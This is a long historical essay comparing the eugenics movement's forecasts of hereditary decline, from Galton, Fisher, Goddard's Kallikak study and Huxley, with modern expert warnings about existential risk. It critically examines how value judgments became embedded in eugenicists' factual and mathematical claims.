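# Lessons from the eugenics movement for expert claims about humanity's long-term future

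## What was eugenics, and why compare it with warnings about the long-term future?

Eugenics was the project of improving a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children. In the first half of the twentieth century it was a field of research and a social movement, and it became law in several countries. Its supporters, many of them eminent scientists, warned that their nations were decaying because the wrong people were having the most children. Today other scholars warn that humanity could go extinct or permanently lose most of the value its future could have had, and they too want governments to act. The dangers they describe have little in common with the eugenicists' fears, but the two groups construct their warnings in more similar ways, and we have a century of evidence about what happened after the eugenicists gave theirs.

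### Galton's word

The English polymath Francis Galton, a half-cousin of Charles Darwin, coined "eugenics" in 1883 from the Greek for "good in stock". In the footnote that introduced the word, reprinted in Karl Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, he wrote that he wanted a short name for the science of improving stock. The science would cover "judicious mating" and anything else that might "give to the more suitable races or strains of blood a better chance" against the less suitable.

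Two decades later, in *Eugenics*, a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton (1904) said eugenics should get the "useful classes" to supply more than their share of the nation's children. He proposed teaching the laws of heredity, finding out how fast each class had reproduced in ancient and modern nations, keeping records of "thriving" families, and turning social opinion against unsuitable marriages. In time, he wanted eugenics to enter the national conscience "like a new religion". He also warned that hasty action would discredit the science by raising hopes of a golden age that would not arrive.

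Writers usually distinguish two forms of eugenics. Positive eugenics encourages births among people judged superior, and negative eugenics discourages or prevents births among people judged inferior. British eugenicists wanted both, including tax relief for middle-class parents and sterilisation for people whom doctors classed as mentally deficient. Stack (2024) points out in *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics* that Galton used neither label in his major writings, and that the labels caught on only around the end of the First World War, at first in the United States. The line between the two forms is not firm, and both require somebody to decide beforehand which people are superior.

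### From 1865 to the 1950s

The philosopher Robert Wilson (2017), in *Eugenics and Philosophy*, dates the eugenic era from roughly 1865 to 1945. Galton published his first articles on inherited talent in 1865. A Russian doctor, Vasilii Florinskii, published essays on human "perfection and degeneration" at about the same time. Neither man knew of the other's work, according to Krementsov (2018) in *Science of the Future*, a history of eugenics in Russia. Florinskii's essays were ignored, and Galton's proposals fared little better for a generation. In *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism*, the historian of economics Thomas Leonard says he thinks Galton's proposals struggled because nobody could put eugenics into practice until governments took on wider powers around the turn of the century.

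Organised eugenics in Britain dates from 1907, when supporters founded the Eugenics Education Society in London. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* as chiefly a propaganda body that gave lectures, issued publications and tried to influence government policy. By the outbreak of war in 1914 it had more than 1,000 members, among them doctors, politicians, lawyers, teachers and clergy. In 1912 it organised the First International Eugenics Congress, where the former prime minister Arthur Balfour welcomed the delegates. Two more congresses followed, in 1921 and 1932.

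By then there were eugenics movements in Canada, France, Japan, Russia, Scandinavia, Romania, China and Latin America, and in 1933 an American eugenicist, Paul Popenoe, boasted that sterilisation laws covered jurisdictions with 150 million people. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, a 2025 review, says these movements shared the ideas that heredity explains much of the difference between people and that selective breeding could improve the species. Otherwise they varied a good deal. In Krementsov's example, eugenicists in the United States proposed to address rising crime with sterilisation, those in Britain with confinement in institutions, and those in the Soviet Union with re-education. Most Soviet eugenicists criticised sterilisation, and one of them instead favoured inseminating willing women with the sperm of talented men.

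The movement began to lose ground in the 1930s and lost much more after 1945. *Is routine prenatal screening and testing fundamentally incompatible with a commitment to reproductive choice?* gives three reasons: the Nazi atrocities, the growth of welare states in which the old "pauper class" disappeared, and the discovery that eugenicists had been wrong about the causes of human deficiencies. The historian Diane Paul writes in *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics* that eugenics had lost its scientific status by the 1950s. Lionel Penrose, who held the chair of eugenics at University College London and disliked the word, renamed the journal *Annals of Eugenics* as *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, and by 1963 he had removed "eugenics" from his department's title.

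The word "eugenics" and its scientific prestige declined much faster than the practice. Aylward and colleagues stress that eugenics organisations carried on after the war, as did sterilisation programmes in the United States and Canada. Sweden sterilised more than 60,000 people between 1941 and 1975, over 90 per cent of them women, according to figures Leonard cites. Aylward and colleagues also doubt that better genetics ended the movement, since eugenicists had often absorbed new findings or even benefited from them.

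### Who supported it

Eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum, which will probably surprise anyone who knows it mainly through Nazi Germany. Madison Grant, the American author of *The Passing of the Great Race*, was a reactionary, and Leonard counts Galton as a social conservative. But Leonard also calls eugenics "the broadest of churches", and his list includes the socialists Sidney Webb and George Bernard Shaw, the feminist economist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, and the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger, who had started out as a radical anarchist. President Theodore Roosevelt took up the theme repeatedly. Kelly Miller, a Black scholar writing in 1917, worried that the professors of Howard University had too few children compared with other African Americans. *Decolonising the Present by Colonising the Past?*, a history of Norwegian physical anthropology, records that the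 project appealed to progressives and radical reformers in Norway and in Scandinavia generally.

Leading scientists supported eugenics, though after the war it became common to dismiss it as the hobby of cranks. Ronald Fisher, among the most important statisticians and evolutionary theorists of the century, helped found the Cambridge University Eugenics Society as an undergraduate and remained a eugenicist until he died. Early in his career, the Eugenics Education Society paid him £100 a year, plus his train fare, for about a quarter of his working time, and he wrote several of his important early papers in its offices. The first two presidents of Britain's Genetical Society, Balfour and the geneticist Reginald Punnett, also belonged to the eugenics society. Diane Paul and Hamish Spencer, cited by Leonard, count only one Mendelian geneticist in the United States before the 1930s, Thomas Hunt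 Morgan, who rejected the idea that bad heredity produced socially undesirable traits.

Not all scientists supported eugenics, though, and those who took part had different aims. Fisher was a political conservative. J. B. S. Haldane, his equal as a mathematical geneticist, became a Marxist and complained that many eugenicists wanted to cure the evils of economic inequality by keeping the inequality. Yet Haldane remained open all his life to scientifically guided control of human evolution. Penrose and the biologist Lancelot Hogben went further and attacked the movement's science as well as its snobbery. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was an earlier critic. In 1912 he told an interviewer that eugenics was the meddling of "an arrogant, scientific priestcraft". Wallace believed as firmly as Galton in the power of heredity, but he denied that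 a select few could improve on natural selection.

### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined existential risk, the risk of such a catastrophe, in *Existential Risks* (2002), and definitions still differ. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition can't simply be extinction, at least because the universe will one day be unable to support anybody, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. The idea is fairly new. People have always told stories about the end of the world, but *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by Beard and Torres (2024), observes that in religious versions humanity nearly always survives somewhere, on earth or in an afterlife. Existential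 risk concerns an end that is total and irreversible and comes about through the laws of nature rather than the will of a god, though humans may well cause it. Scientists did not agree that anything but the slow running down of the universe could bring about such an end until the second half of the twentieth century, when nuclear weapons prompted the first sustained scientific concern. A research field took shape only after 2000.

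Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism, roughly, as the ethical view that making the far future go better is one of the chief moral tasks of the present day. Ordinary appeals to think ahead, such as those about climate change, tend to concern decades, whereas longtermists consider thousands or millions of years and therefore a very large number of people who do not yet exist. One can worry about existential risk without being a longtermist, since a catastrophe in the next fifty years would be bad enough for the people alive to suffer it. Longtermism gives more reason to worry because it also counts everyone who would have lived afterwards.

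### Facts, value judgments and mixed claims

A newspaper's report that commuters in some city spend ninety minutes a day travelling is a factual claim, which someone could check by timing their journeys. A columnist who replies that nobody ought to spend so much of life on a train is making a value judgment, a claim about what is good or bad, which measuring travel times can't settle.

Psychologists publish claims such as "long commutes go with lower well-being." This looks like the newspaper's claim, since researchers test it with surveys and statistics and it could turn out false. But they first have to decide what well-being is. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, finds three answers in use among psychologists: a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, or good functioning, including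 competence and a sense of meaning. A surgeon who hates her commute but loves her work might do badly by the first measure and well by the other two, and choosing between the measures means taking a view about what makes a life go well.

Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims. On her definition a hypothesis is mixed if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
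2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. ("Prudential" here means concerning what is good for a person.)

She does not regard this as a fault. Claims about health and unemployment are also mixed, and she argues that science should keep such claims and find rules for using them properly. Mixing does not imply bias or fraud either. An honest researcher who adopts a standard questionnaire makes a mixed claim, because the founders of the research programme built the judgment into the questionnaire. The researcher may never have thought about that judgment.

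Eugenics relied throughout on mixed claims, which combine factual claims with value judgments. In 1907 Sidney Webb repeated Pearson's figure that a quarter of the nation's parents were producing half of the next generation, and concluded that this could "hardly result in anything but national deterioration". The figure is a factual claim, but calling the result "deterioration" depends on a view about which parents it would be good to have more of. Webb would have welcomed the same figure if he had admired the people in that quarter.

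Galton thought eugenics could avoid moral disagreement. In his 1904 lecture, he proposed to leave morals "as far as possible out of the discussion" and imagined the animals in a zoo trying to agree on a moral code. They fail, but they all agree that it is better to be healthy than sick and vigorous than weak, and Galton took this to be all that eugenics needed. That may be a fair start. Within a page, though, he went beyond what the animals had agreed on. He included manliness and a courteous disposition among the qualities that anyone but a "crank" would look for, and soon afterwards he sorted whole classes of society by their "civic usefulness".

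Claims about existential risk can be mixed in the same sense. "A nuclear war would kill every human being" is a factual claim, though it may be hard to test. "A nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe" is mixed because it also includes a value judgment, which matters most if some people survive. Judging whether their descendants' world has lost most of the value the future could have had requires a view about what makes a future valuable.

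### The comparison

In both eugenics and warnings about the long-term future, experts forecast a distant harm to humanity and offer the forecast as a reason for policy now. Both forecasts rest partly on a view of what is worth preserving.

Eugenicists cared about posterity, though some people remember only the cruelty. Galton appealed to it from early on. In an 1869 passage quoted in Popular Science Monthly's *Francis Galton*, he described a duty to use each generation's power over heredity in the way "most advantageous to future inhabitants of the earth". *Human dignity in the Nazi era* gives his later definition of eugenics, which concerns the "racial qualities of future generations". Roosevelt believed the unfit were having more children than the fit, and called this the "greatest problem of civilization". Writers on existential risk likewise speak for people not yet born, rank existential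 risk among the most important problems, and ask for research money and international coordination now.

This resemblance is narrow, but it justifies checking more closely both the evidence behind a forecast and the value judgments in it, because respected people in eugenics let value judgments pass as part of the evidence. It does not show that any present claim about existential risk is false, and plenty of sound warnings have the same three features. Nor does it make the policies alike, since a treaty on nuclear weapons has little in common with a sterilisation order. Whether one body of thought descends from the other is a question for historians.

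The career of the American geneticist Hermann Muller shows why an expert's claims have to be checked one by one. Muller was a left-wing eugenicist, one of several whom Krementsov describes as influenced by Soviet eugenics. He also received a Nobel Prize in 1946 for discovering that radiation causes genetic mutations, and his views on breeding are not evidence for or against that discovery. Beard and Torres place him among the scientists behind the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

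## How did eugenicists turn judgments of human worth into a forecast of decline?

Sidney Webb's fear of "national deterioration" and Roosevelt's alarm about the birth rate rest on the same argument, though few eugenicists wrote it out in full. It has six steps:

1. Some people are of higher quality than others. (A value judgment.)
2. People inherit most of their quality from their parents. (Mixed.)
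3. People of lower quality have more children. (Mixed.)
4. So the average quality of the population falls with each generation. (Mixed.)
5. Civilisation depends on that quality. (Mixed.)
6. So society must control who has children. (A value judgment, plus an unstated factual claim that the control would work.)

Scientists can measure family sizes and study heredity, but nobody can test the mixed claims until somebody has decided what "quality" is.

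To estimate how much a trait such as average height will change in one generation, geneticists multiply two numbers. One is heritability, roughly the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes. The other is the gap between the average parent and the average person, counting each parent once for every child. If parents, counted this way, are 2 centimetres shorter than the average adult and heritability is 0.8, the next generation will be about 1.6 centimetres shorter, provided that diet and everything else stay the same. The calculation is sound and works equally well for other traits, such as freckles, but it gives only the change in the average, and a fall in average height is a decline only if it is better to be tall.

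A forecast of decline does not by itself justify controlling reproduction. Someone could accept that the population's average quality was falling and still think that the state should not decide who has children, or that the money for eugenic programs would do more good in schools.

### Class as a measure of worth

Governments recorded occupations and births but had no comparable records of people's inborn abilities, so many eugenicists used social class as a stand-in for quality. Ronald Fisher did so as an undergraduate, when he warned in a talk that "the most valuable classes" had a considerably lower birth rate than the population in general (quoted in Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021, *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*). Substituting class for quality made the claim about birth rates a factual one that a census could test. Fisher complained that good figures were hard to find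 and campaigned for better questions in the 1931 census.

If "quality" means class, however, it is doubtful that people inherit it biologically. A barrister's son may become a barrister because of his genes, but he also gets a barrister's money, schooling and friends. If "quality" means inborn ability, eugenicists had very little evidence on whether people with less of it had more children. The argument works only if both claims are true under the same meaning, and eugenicists tended to switch between meanings.

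Fisher linked the two because he thought that able people rise, so that over time a society sorts its talent into the upper classes. By those classes he meant "brain-workers" more than titled families, and he wanted people to attach prestige to "biological fitness" instead of ancient pedigree or wealth. In 1930 he told a correspondent that equal opportunities would build up the genetic differences between classes, since talent would rise wherever it was born. That is a fair argument about a society with equal opportunities, but Britain in 1930 lacked them. Bodmer and colleagues point out that access to good schooling heavily favoured the well-off.

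### Words that describe and condemn

The shift from judging people's worth to forecasting decline was easy to miss because eugenicists used the same words to describe people and to judge them. In evolutionary biology, an organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it leaves. By that measure, the large, poor families whom eugenicists feared were among the fittest people in Britain. Fisher recognized this in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In a passage quoted in *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (Asher, 2025), he wrote that where the lower occupations have more children, a society's biological successes are mostly "its social failures", and its prosperous people are on the whole "the biological failures".

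Yet in the same passage Fisher wanted a population "fit, by their mutual services, for existence in society". Elsewhere in the book, in lines that Collins (2013) quotes in *The success of the productive*, he said that "hereditary proclivities" undoubtedly form the basis of "man's fitness for social life". Fitness for social life depends on which services one values, and counting children can't measure it. A reader who has just followed Fisher's mathematics of reproductive fitness could easily mistake social fitness for another biological quantity.

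"Defective" implies a standard that a person fails to meet. Sometimes almost everyone accepts the standard, including the person concerned, as with an inherited disease that kills in middle age. Eugenicists also called whole people defective, often on far weaker grounds.

"Feeble-minded" was the most important of these terms. *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), a review by the editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, cited a definition that combined a medical cause with a social test. A feeble-minded person had a mental defect, from birth or an early age, caused by incomplete or abnormal development, and as a result could not perform the duties of a member of society "in the position of life to which he is born". To apply this definition, a doctor had to decide what duties went with each position, so a duke's son and a farmhand's son would face different tests. A man might fail because he was badly taught,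 underfed or unlucky, but anyone who called him feeble-minded attributed the failure to his development.

This reasoning was circular. Duggan (1915), in *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences*, reviewed a book by the American psychologist Henry Herbert Goddard and repeated that half of all paupers, habitual drunkards and prostitutes were feeble-minded. But investigators also treated poverty and vice as signs of feeble-mindedness, so such figures are weak evidence that feeble-mindedness caused them. Goddard himself reported that 52 of 56 girls on probation from a Massachusetts reformatory were feeble-minded. He said the figure came from mental tests, but also that the girls had been selected partly for being troublesome, and that their behaviour "of itself, pointed toward feeble-mindedness".

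### Goddard and the Kallikaks

Goddard directed the research laboratory of the Vineland Training School in New Jersey, an institution for children classed as feeble-minded. *At a Glance* (2024), a history of eugenic family studies, credits him with establishing "moron" as a clinical term, which he used for the mildest grade of feeble-mindedness. His most famous work, *The Kallikak Family* (Goddard, 1913; first published in 1912), is a study of the ancestors of one pupil, whom he called Deborah. He also invented the family's surname.

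In Goddard's account, Martin Kallikak, a soldier in the American Revolution, had a son by a girl he met in a tavern and later married a woman of good family. Goddard counted 480 descendants of this son and classed 143 as feeble-minded and 46 as normal. He counted 496 descendants of the marriage and classed them all as normal. Goddard called the case "a natural experiment of remarkable value" because the two lines shared a forefather and, he maintained, practically the same environment.

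The counts leave 291 of the 480 people, about six in ten, unknown or doubtful. Goddard also gave a total of 1,146 for a wider group that included families who had married in, but his figures for the feeble-minded (262), the normal (197) and the undetermined (581) add up to only 1,040.

A bigger problem is how Goddard's field workers classified people, many of whom had died long before. The workers, women who had spent weeks at Vineland learning to recognise feeble-mindedness, asked relatives, neighbours, employers and ministers how a person had lived, earned money and raised children, and what reputation he or she had. Goddard believed that this was frequently enough to classify someone "with a high degree of accuracy". He wrote that an experienced worker could infer the condition of people she had never seen if informants described them in the same language as people she had seen. A neighbour's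 low opinion could therefore be recorded on a chart and counted in a percentage.

The contrast depends on the tavern girl having been feeble-minded, and Goddard did not know her name. An old farmer told part of the story to the field worker Elizabeth Kite, but the girl had died before his time and he had only heard people talk about her.

Kite's judgments were not much more careful when she met the family in person. One February morning she visited a couple and their children in the back shed of a tenement. The mother got a deaf boy out of bed, wearing a suit he evidently slept in, and Kite wrote that "a glance sufficed to establish his mentality". She judged from the father's face that he had the mind of a child. The children seldom went to school because they seldom had shoes. In a city slum, where another father earned a dollar a day, she looked at a twelve-year-old girl and concluded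 that "there was no mind there". Kite did accept that city life was partly responsible for some of the children's languid look. Otherwise, the account Goddard printed presents the cold and dirt as further evidence of bad heredity. According to an encyclopedia article on *The Kallikak Family*, the psychiatrist Abraham Myerson commented in 1922 that diagnosis at a glance was "an unexplained miracle to me".

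Goddard also explained away most of the evidence against him. Deborah's two youngest half-siblings tested normal for their ages, but he wrote that there was good reason to expect the defect to appear later. Several children from the bad line grew up in good families and turned out normal. Goddard admitted that this was "certainly significant", then suggested that they might have been morons whom untrained people had mistaken for normal. He also cited a girl who proved feeble-minded despite a careful upbringing, which is a fairer reply, but a single case is weak evidence. In the respectable line he found two alcoholics, both physicians, and one man who was "sexually loose", and he called these men somewhat degenerate but not defective. In the other line, drink and sexual misconduct repeatedly appear beside the label "feeble-minded".

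Goddard generalized from this one family to the nation, warning that there were Kallikak families "all about us" and that they were multiplying at twice the rate of the general population. He gave no source for that rate. He later rejected the method and conclusions of his study, *The Kallikak family*, according to an online bibliography of medical history.

### Haldane, Fisher and the fall of civilisations

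Goddard worried about crime, drunkenness and slums. In Britain between the wars, several eugenicists applied the same argument to civilisation. Harper (2021) collects examples in *Elites Against Extinction*, an essay on the history of ideas about human extinction. Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles and president of the Eugenics Society, warned in 1925 that biological decay would bring down civilisation unless eugenicists curbed the reproduction of the unfit. C. J. Bond, a doctor, told the society in 1928 that the fertility of the elite might decide "race survival in the future".

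J. B. S. Haldane's short book *Daedalus* (1923) states the forecast in one sentence of an imaginary essay, written 150 years in the future by a rather dim undergraduate. By then, children develop outside the womb, a process Haldane called ectogenesis, so society can choose their parents. The student writes that without ectogenesis "there can be little doubt" that civilisation would have collapsed, because "the less desirable members of the population" were having more children in almost every country. Since these are a fictional student's words, it would be rash to treat them as a prediction by Haldane, who later attacked much of the movement's reasoning. But the student expects his tutor to agree, and sees no need to explain who the less desirable people are or who judges them so.

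Fisher meant his forecast seriously. His 1926 essay "Eugenics: Can it Solve the Problem of Decay of Civilizations?" argued, in Harper's summary, that guided evolution might permanently protect society from disaster. Four years later he set out the theory at length in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. Its first seven chapters, which biologists still admire, cover genetics and evolution, and the last five are about human society.

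Fisher wanted to explain why civilisations such as Egypt and Babylon had risen and then decayed. He assumed that people inherit mental and moral qualities by the same laws as physical ones. He thought that the most powerful families in early tribal societies were also the largest, and that a hero's prestige helped all his kin, so courage and other admired qualities spread. Asher quotes his conclusion that this "social promotion of fertility" had shaped human evolution much more powerfully than the direct selection of individuals.

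Fisher thought the process goes into reverse in a society built on private wealth. A couple with two children can give each of them more schooling and a larger inheritance than a couple with eight, so children from small families rise more easily. Fisher believed that people partly inherit their fertility, as they do their talents, so those who rise because they have few siblings bring a tendency to have few children into the upper classes. There they marry people who have risen by ability, since a social class, as Fisher defined it, is a set of families who can intermarry without social obstacles. Over the generations, the same people come to carry both talent and low fertility. The upper classes fail to replace themselves and recruit able people from below, whose descendants dwindle in turn, until, he expected, the society runs short of people who can lead it.

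Parts of Fisher's ingenious theory can be tested. Bodmer and colleagues report that later data did not support the simple inverse relation between intelligence and fertility that it implies. There was little evidence to test it for the ancient world, because there are no figures from Egypt or Babylon on how many children talented people had. Fisher was largely interpreting their history in terms of modern Britain.

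Fisher's value judgments lie mainly in his assumptions. He measured a civilisation by its leaders and assumed that, on the whole, the people at the top had the qualities worth keeping. Asher, who admires the theory, observes that Fisher never discussed whether civilised life is better for the individuals who live it. Bodmer and colleagues point out an awkward implication that Fisher did not mention. If tribal life preserves good hereditary qualities and civilisation wastes them, then people outside civilisation should have more of those qualities.

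Fisher's favourite remedy, family allowances, was much milder than his diagnosis might suggest. According to the historian Aylward, he campaigned energetically for them, hoping to raise the number of births in the middle and upper classes. He wanted payments large enough that, on average, parents would live as well as people without children. He told Leonard Darwin that under such a scheme a growing family would raise the living standard of "the competent" and lower that of "the incompetent". He also supported voluntary sterilisation for people classed as feeble-minded. Goddard, who had much the same fear, recommended segregating them so that they could not have children.

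### Was Fisher's argument about class or race?

In 2020 the historian Richard Evans wrote that when Fisher blamed the fall of civilisations on the fertility of people of low genetic value, he meant black and brown people. Asher traces the wording to an online petition, which had taken it from a blog post, and argues that the claim misreads the book. The groups Fisher compared were social classes within one society. He wrote that peoples "of very different races" had repeatedly become civilised, and he disputed the white supremacist Arthur de Gobineau's claim that great civilisations depended on white founders. He also thought that a mixed population might surpass both parent races if selection favoured the better types. Bodmer and colleagues also think the argument concerns differences within populations. Although Walter Bodmer was one of Fisher's last graduate students, the quoted passages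 support this reading.

Fisher did believe in inborn mental differences between races. In comments on a UNESCO statement on race in the early 1950s, which Bodmer and colleagues quote, he wanted the statement to say that human groups differ in their inborn intellectual and emotional capacities. In 1954 he wrote privately that propaganda for racial mixing in North America could do "nothing but harm", which is hard to reconcile with what he had published in 1930. Evans's charge still fails as a reading of the book. But the argument is unsound even when read as being about class, because Fisher had to assume that success in British society revealed inborn worth.

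### Huxley's lecture

Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist who later popularised the word "transhumanism", attacked that assumption from inside the movement. Huxley (1924) stressed in a magazine article, *Eugenics and heredity*, how strongly hereditary characters resist change. By 17 February 1936, when he gave the Eugenics Society's Galton Lecture, he thought eugenicists had badly underrated the environment.

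In his published lecture *Eugenics and Society*, Huxley discussed figures that eugenicists liked to cite. Fourteen-year-old boys at a Liverpool secondary school were on average six and a half inches taller than boys at a council school in a poor district. In intelligence tests, twelve-year-old Londoners scored almost a year ahead of their age if they went to a good school, and a year behind it if they went to a poor one. An earlier writer had concluded that most such differences were hereditary. Huxley answered with recent research by the nutritionist John Orr. Rats that Orr fed the diet of the poorer classes in Aberdeen grew up weak and prone to disease, while rats on the same diet with added vitamins and minerals thrived. Huxley said that nobody had any "scientific or other right" to call a class constitutionally inferior until everyone had the chance to eat equally well.

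Huxley was equally critical of racial claims. He called Nordic supremacy a myth and proposed dropping the word "race" for human beings altogether. He told his audience that merely favouring the upper classes was right-wing politics, merely favouring the proletariat was left-wing politics, and neither was eugenics. He warned that without a long view, eugenicists might mistake "a mere glorification of our prejudices" for their ideal.

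Yet Huxley kept the forecast. In the full text, which he reprinted in *The Uniqueness of Man* (1941), he called Fisher's account of fertility and social success brilliant. Huxley wanted to equalise conditions so that scientists could see which differences were genetic. But in the same passage he predicted, before any such test, that the professional classes would turn out to be a "reservoir of superior germ-plasm" and that a "social problem group" would remain at the bottom as a target for segregation and sterilisation.

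Near the end of the lecture, Huxley gave another reason to expect decay, which did not depend on the poor having large families. He said that harmful mutations far outnumbered useful ones in every organism studied so far. Natural selection normally removed the harmful ones, but he argued that medicine, charity and social services now allowed many people who carried them to survive and have children. Unless somebody checked this process, he said, "humanity will gradually destroy itself from within".

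He was right that mutations do harm more often than they help, and that weaker selection lets more harmful ones persist. But he described the process as slow and gave no rate or date for it, so his listeners could not check whether he was wrong. As evidence that this was happening in humans, he cited the "all-too-obvious" number of hereditary defects in civilised populations, but a large number at one time does not show an increase. How harmful a gene is also depends on how people live, since inherited short sight could ruin a hunter but an office worker can correct it with glasses.

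Huxley explained how much eugenic quality depends on the society one has in mind. If eugenicists took the existing class system as permanent, he said, they would have to breed for "docility" in the majority and leadership in the few, since talent among the poor would only lead to frustration and revolt. If they planned for an ideal society, they would breed for health, intelligence and every kind of special talent. He conceded that people's ideals might be too different to reconcile. Then he put the difficulty "on one side" and described the society he thought "men of goodwill" would want.

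## What did the eugenicists' numbers show, and did their forecasts come true?

Huxley gave no rate for the decline he feared from mutations, and Fisher gave none for the decay of civilisations, but eugenicists did give numbers on two other subjects. In 1924 Fisher calculated how much sterilisation would reduce feeble-mindedness in one generation. His arithmetic was correct, but it relied on assumptions he thought were wrong. In 1937 the psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted how quickly the nation's intelligence would fall. His prediction had failed by 1950, though that failure is less conclusive than one might expect.

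### The arithmetic of a recessive trait

In the 1910s and 1920s, nearly all geneticists assumed that people inherited feeble-mindedness through a single recessive gene. Everyone has two copies of such a gene, one from each parent, and a recessive trait appears only in people with two faulty copies. People with one faulty copy, called carriers, show no sign of the trait but pass the faulty copy to half of their children, on average.

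Let q be the proportion of copies of the gene in the population that are faulty. If people choose their partners without regard to the trait, a child receives a faulty copy from both parents with probability q × q, so the incidence of the trait is q². An incidence of 1 in 100 therefore means that q is 0.1. A population of 10,000 would then have 100 affected people, 1,800 carriers and 8,100 people with no faulty copy. The carriers have 1,800 of the 2,000 faulty copies, and the affected people have the other 200.

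Suppose that a government prevents all 100 affected people from having children. The other 9,900 people have 19,800 copies, of which 1,800 are faulty, so q falls from one in ten to one in eleven. The incidence among their children is one-eleventh squared, or 1 in 121, which is 17.4 per cent lower than before. If the government does the same for n generations, then

q(n) = q / (1 + nq)

and the incidence is the square of that. Starting from 1 in 100, the results are:

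| Generations | q | Affected people per 10,000 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0.091 | 82.6 | 17.4% |
| 2 | 0.083 | 69.4 | 30.6% |
| 3 | 0.077 | 59.2 | 40.8% |
| 22 | 0.031 | 9.8 | 90.2% |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 | 99% |
| 306 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Progress slows as the trait gets rarer because a growing share of the faulty gene copies is in carriers, whom the policy does not affect.

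### Punnett's pessimism and Fisher's reply

In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, with advice from the mathematician G. H. Hardy, used this arithmetic to work out how long it would take to get rid of feeble-mindedness. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025), a history of the British sterilisation campaign, gives his results. He calculated that it would take 22 generations to get from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, another 68 to reach 1 in 10,000, and another 216 to reach 1 in 100,000. (The article prints the last target as "1000,000", but the formula gives 100,000.) For the United States, Punnett started from a lower estimate of 3 per 1,000. He wrote that getting from there to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years" (quoted in Aylward and McGuire, 2025). The formula gives 298 generations, so his figure, if anything, made the policy look faster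 than it would have been.

Opponents of sterilisation used these figures widely. The Central Association for Mental Welfare put them in its pamphlets, and doctors cited them at a meeting of the British Medical Association in 1923. They even reached a country newspaper in New Zealand. In the Hauraki Plains Gazette's *The Feeble-Minded* (1928), a writer complained about spending a lot of money now for "an exceedingly remote posterity", and added that the 1925 laws of heredity might have been overturned by the time that posterity arrived.

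Punnett was himself a eugenicist and had not meant to help the critics. He still wanted "a world rid of the feebleminded", and concluded that eugenicists had to find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too. On his American figures, more than a tenth of the population were carriers, so this would have been a far larger programme than anyone was proposing. Eliminating every serious recessive disorder this way would have meant restricting even more people, since Penrose (1946) thought it likely that about two people in three carried a gene for at least one.

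Fisher replied in *The Eugenics Review* in 1924, with encouragement from the society's leaders. He kept Punnett's assumptions for the sake of argument and calculated that the incidence of feeble-mindedness would fall by more than 40 per cent after three generations. After one generation, he wrote, "the load of public expenditure and personal misery" it caused would be over 17 per cent lighter. Bodmer and colleagues record that he also tried Punnett's lower starting point, 30 people in 10,000 instead of 100, and reported a reduction of "over 11%" in one generation; the formula gives 10.1 per cent.

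The same calculation discouraged critics and encouraged Fisher because they wanted different things from the policy. If the aim is to have fewer affected people, Fisher's presentation is more sensible, since doctors don't reject a treatment because it can't eradicate a disease. But he counted only the benefits. On the same assumptions, 199 of every 10,000 babies have at least one affected parent, and only 19 of those 199 are affected themselves. To prevent those 19 births, the state would have to sterilise or confine 100 people, and it would also prevent 180 unaffected births.

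At least one doctor at the time raised this problem. According to *Sterilization of the Unfit*, a report of a medical debate, he quoted figures showing that only 33 per cent of children in "mentally defective families" were deficient, and said that preventing 100 cases meant sacrificing 200 normal children. On Punnett's model, the number of normal children sacrificed would be more than 900. Whether that is a loss, and how large, is a value judgment that nobody could derive from the table.

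### Were the assumptions true?

The 17.4 per cent figure depends on the assumptions that a single recessive gene causes every case, that people choose their partners at random, and that officials find every affected person and prevent all of them from having children.

Fisher rejected the single-gene assumption in the same article. He thought there was good evidence for one important recessive gene but that others contributed, and he wrote that "no responsible authority would claim all the feebleminded cases are genetically alike". Bodmer and colleagues add that 1 in 100 is too high an incidence for a trait caused by one harmful recessive gene. The predicted reduction is much smaller for a rarer trait. If the incidence is 1 in 10,000, preventing every affected person from having children reduces it by only 2 per cent in a generation.

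All this still treats feeble-mindedness as wholly genetic. Lionel Penrose spent much of the 1930s examining patients at an institution in Colchester, and concluded in his 1938 survey that mental deficiency had many different causes, some genetic and some environmental. No formula for a single gene can describe a category like that, particularly one defined partly in social terms.

Fisher also disputed the assumption of random mating, and this correction strengthened the case for sterilisation. He argued that feeble-minded people sink to the bottom of society and marry each other. If two affected people have children, all the children are affected. Where such marriages are common, more of the affected children therefore have affected parents, and sterilisation prevents more cases. This reasoning is correct, but Fisher's evidence that such marriages were common came from Henry Goddard's data,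 which Leonard Darwin had passed on to him.

The assumption of a single recessive gene also owed a lot to Goddard. Aylward and colleagues trace it through the Harvard geneticist Edward East, who cited Goddard for it without giving a reference, and whose article inspired Punnett's. Punnett and Fisher were therefore less independent of each other than their quarrel suggests. Their mathematics was careful, but both relied on Goddard's work, and his field workers diagnosed dead people from what neighbours remembered of them.

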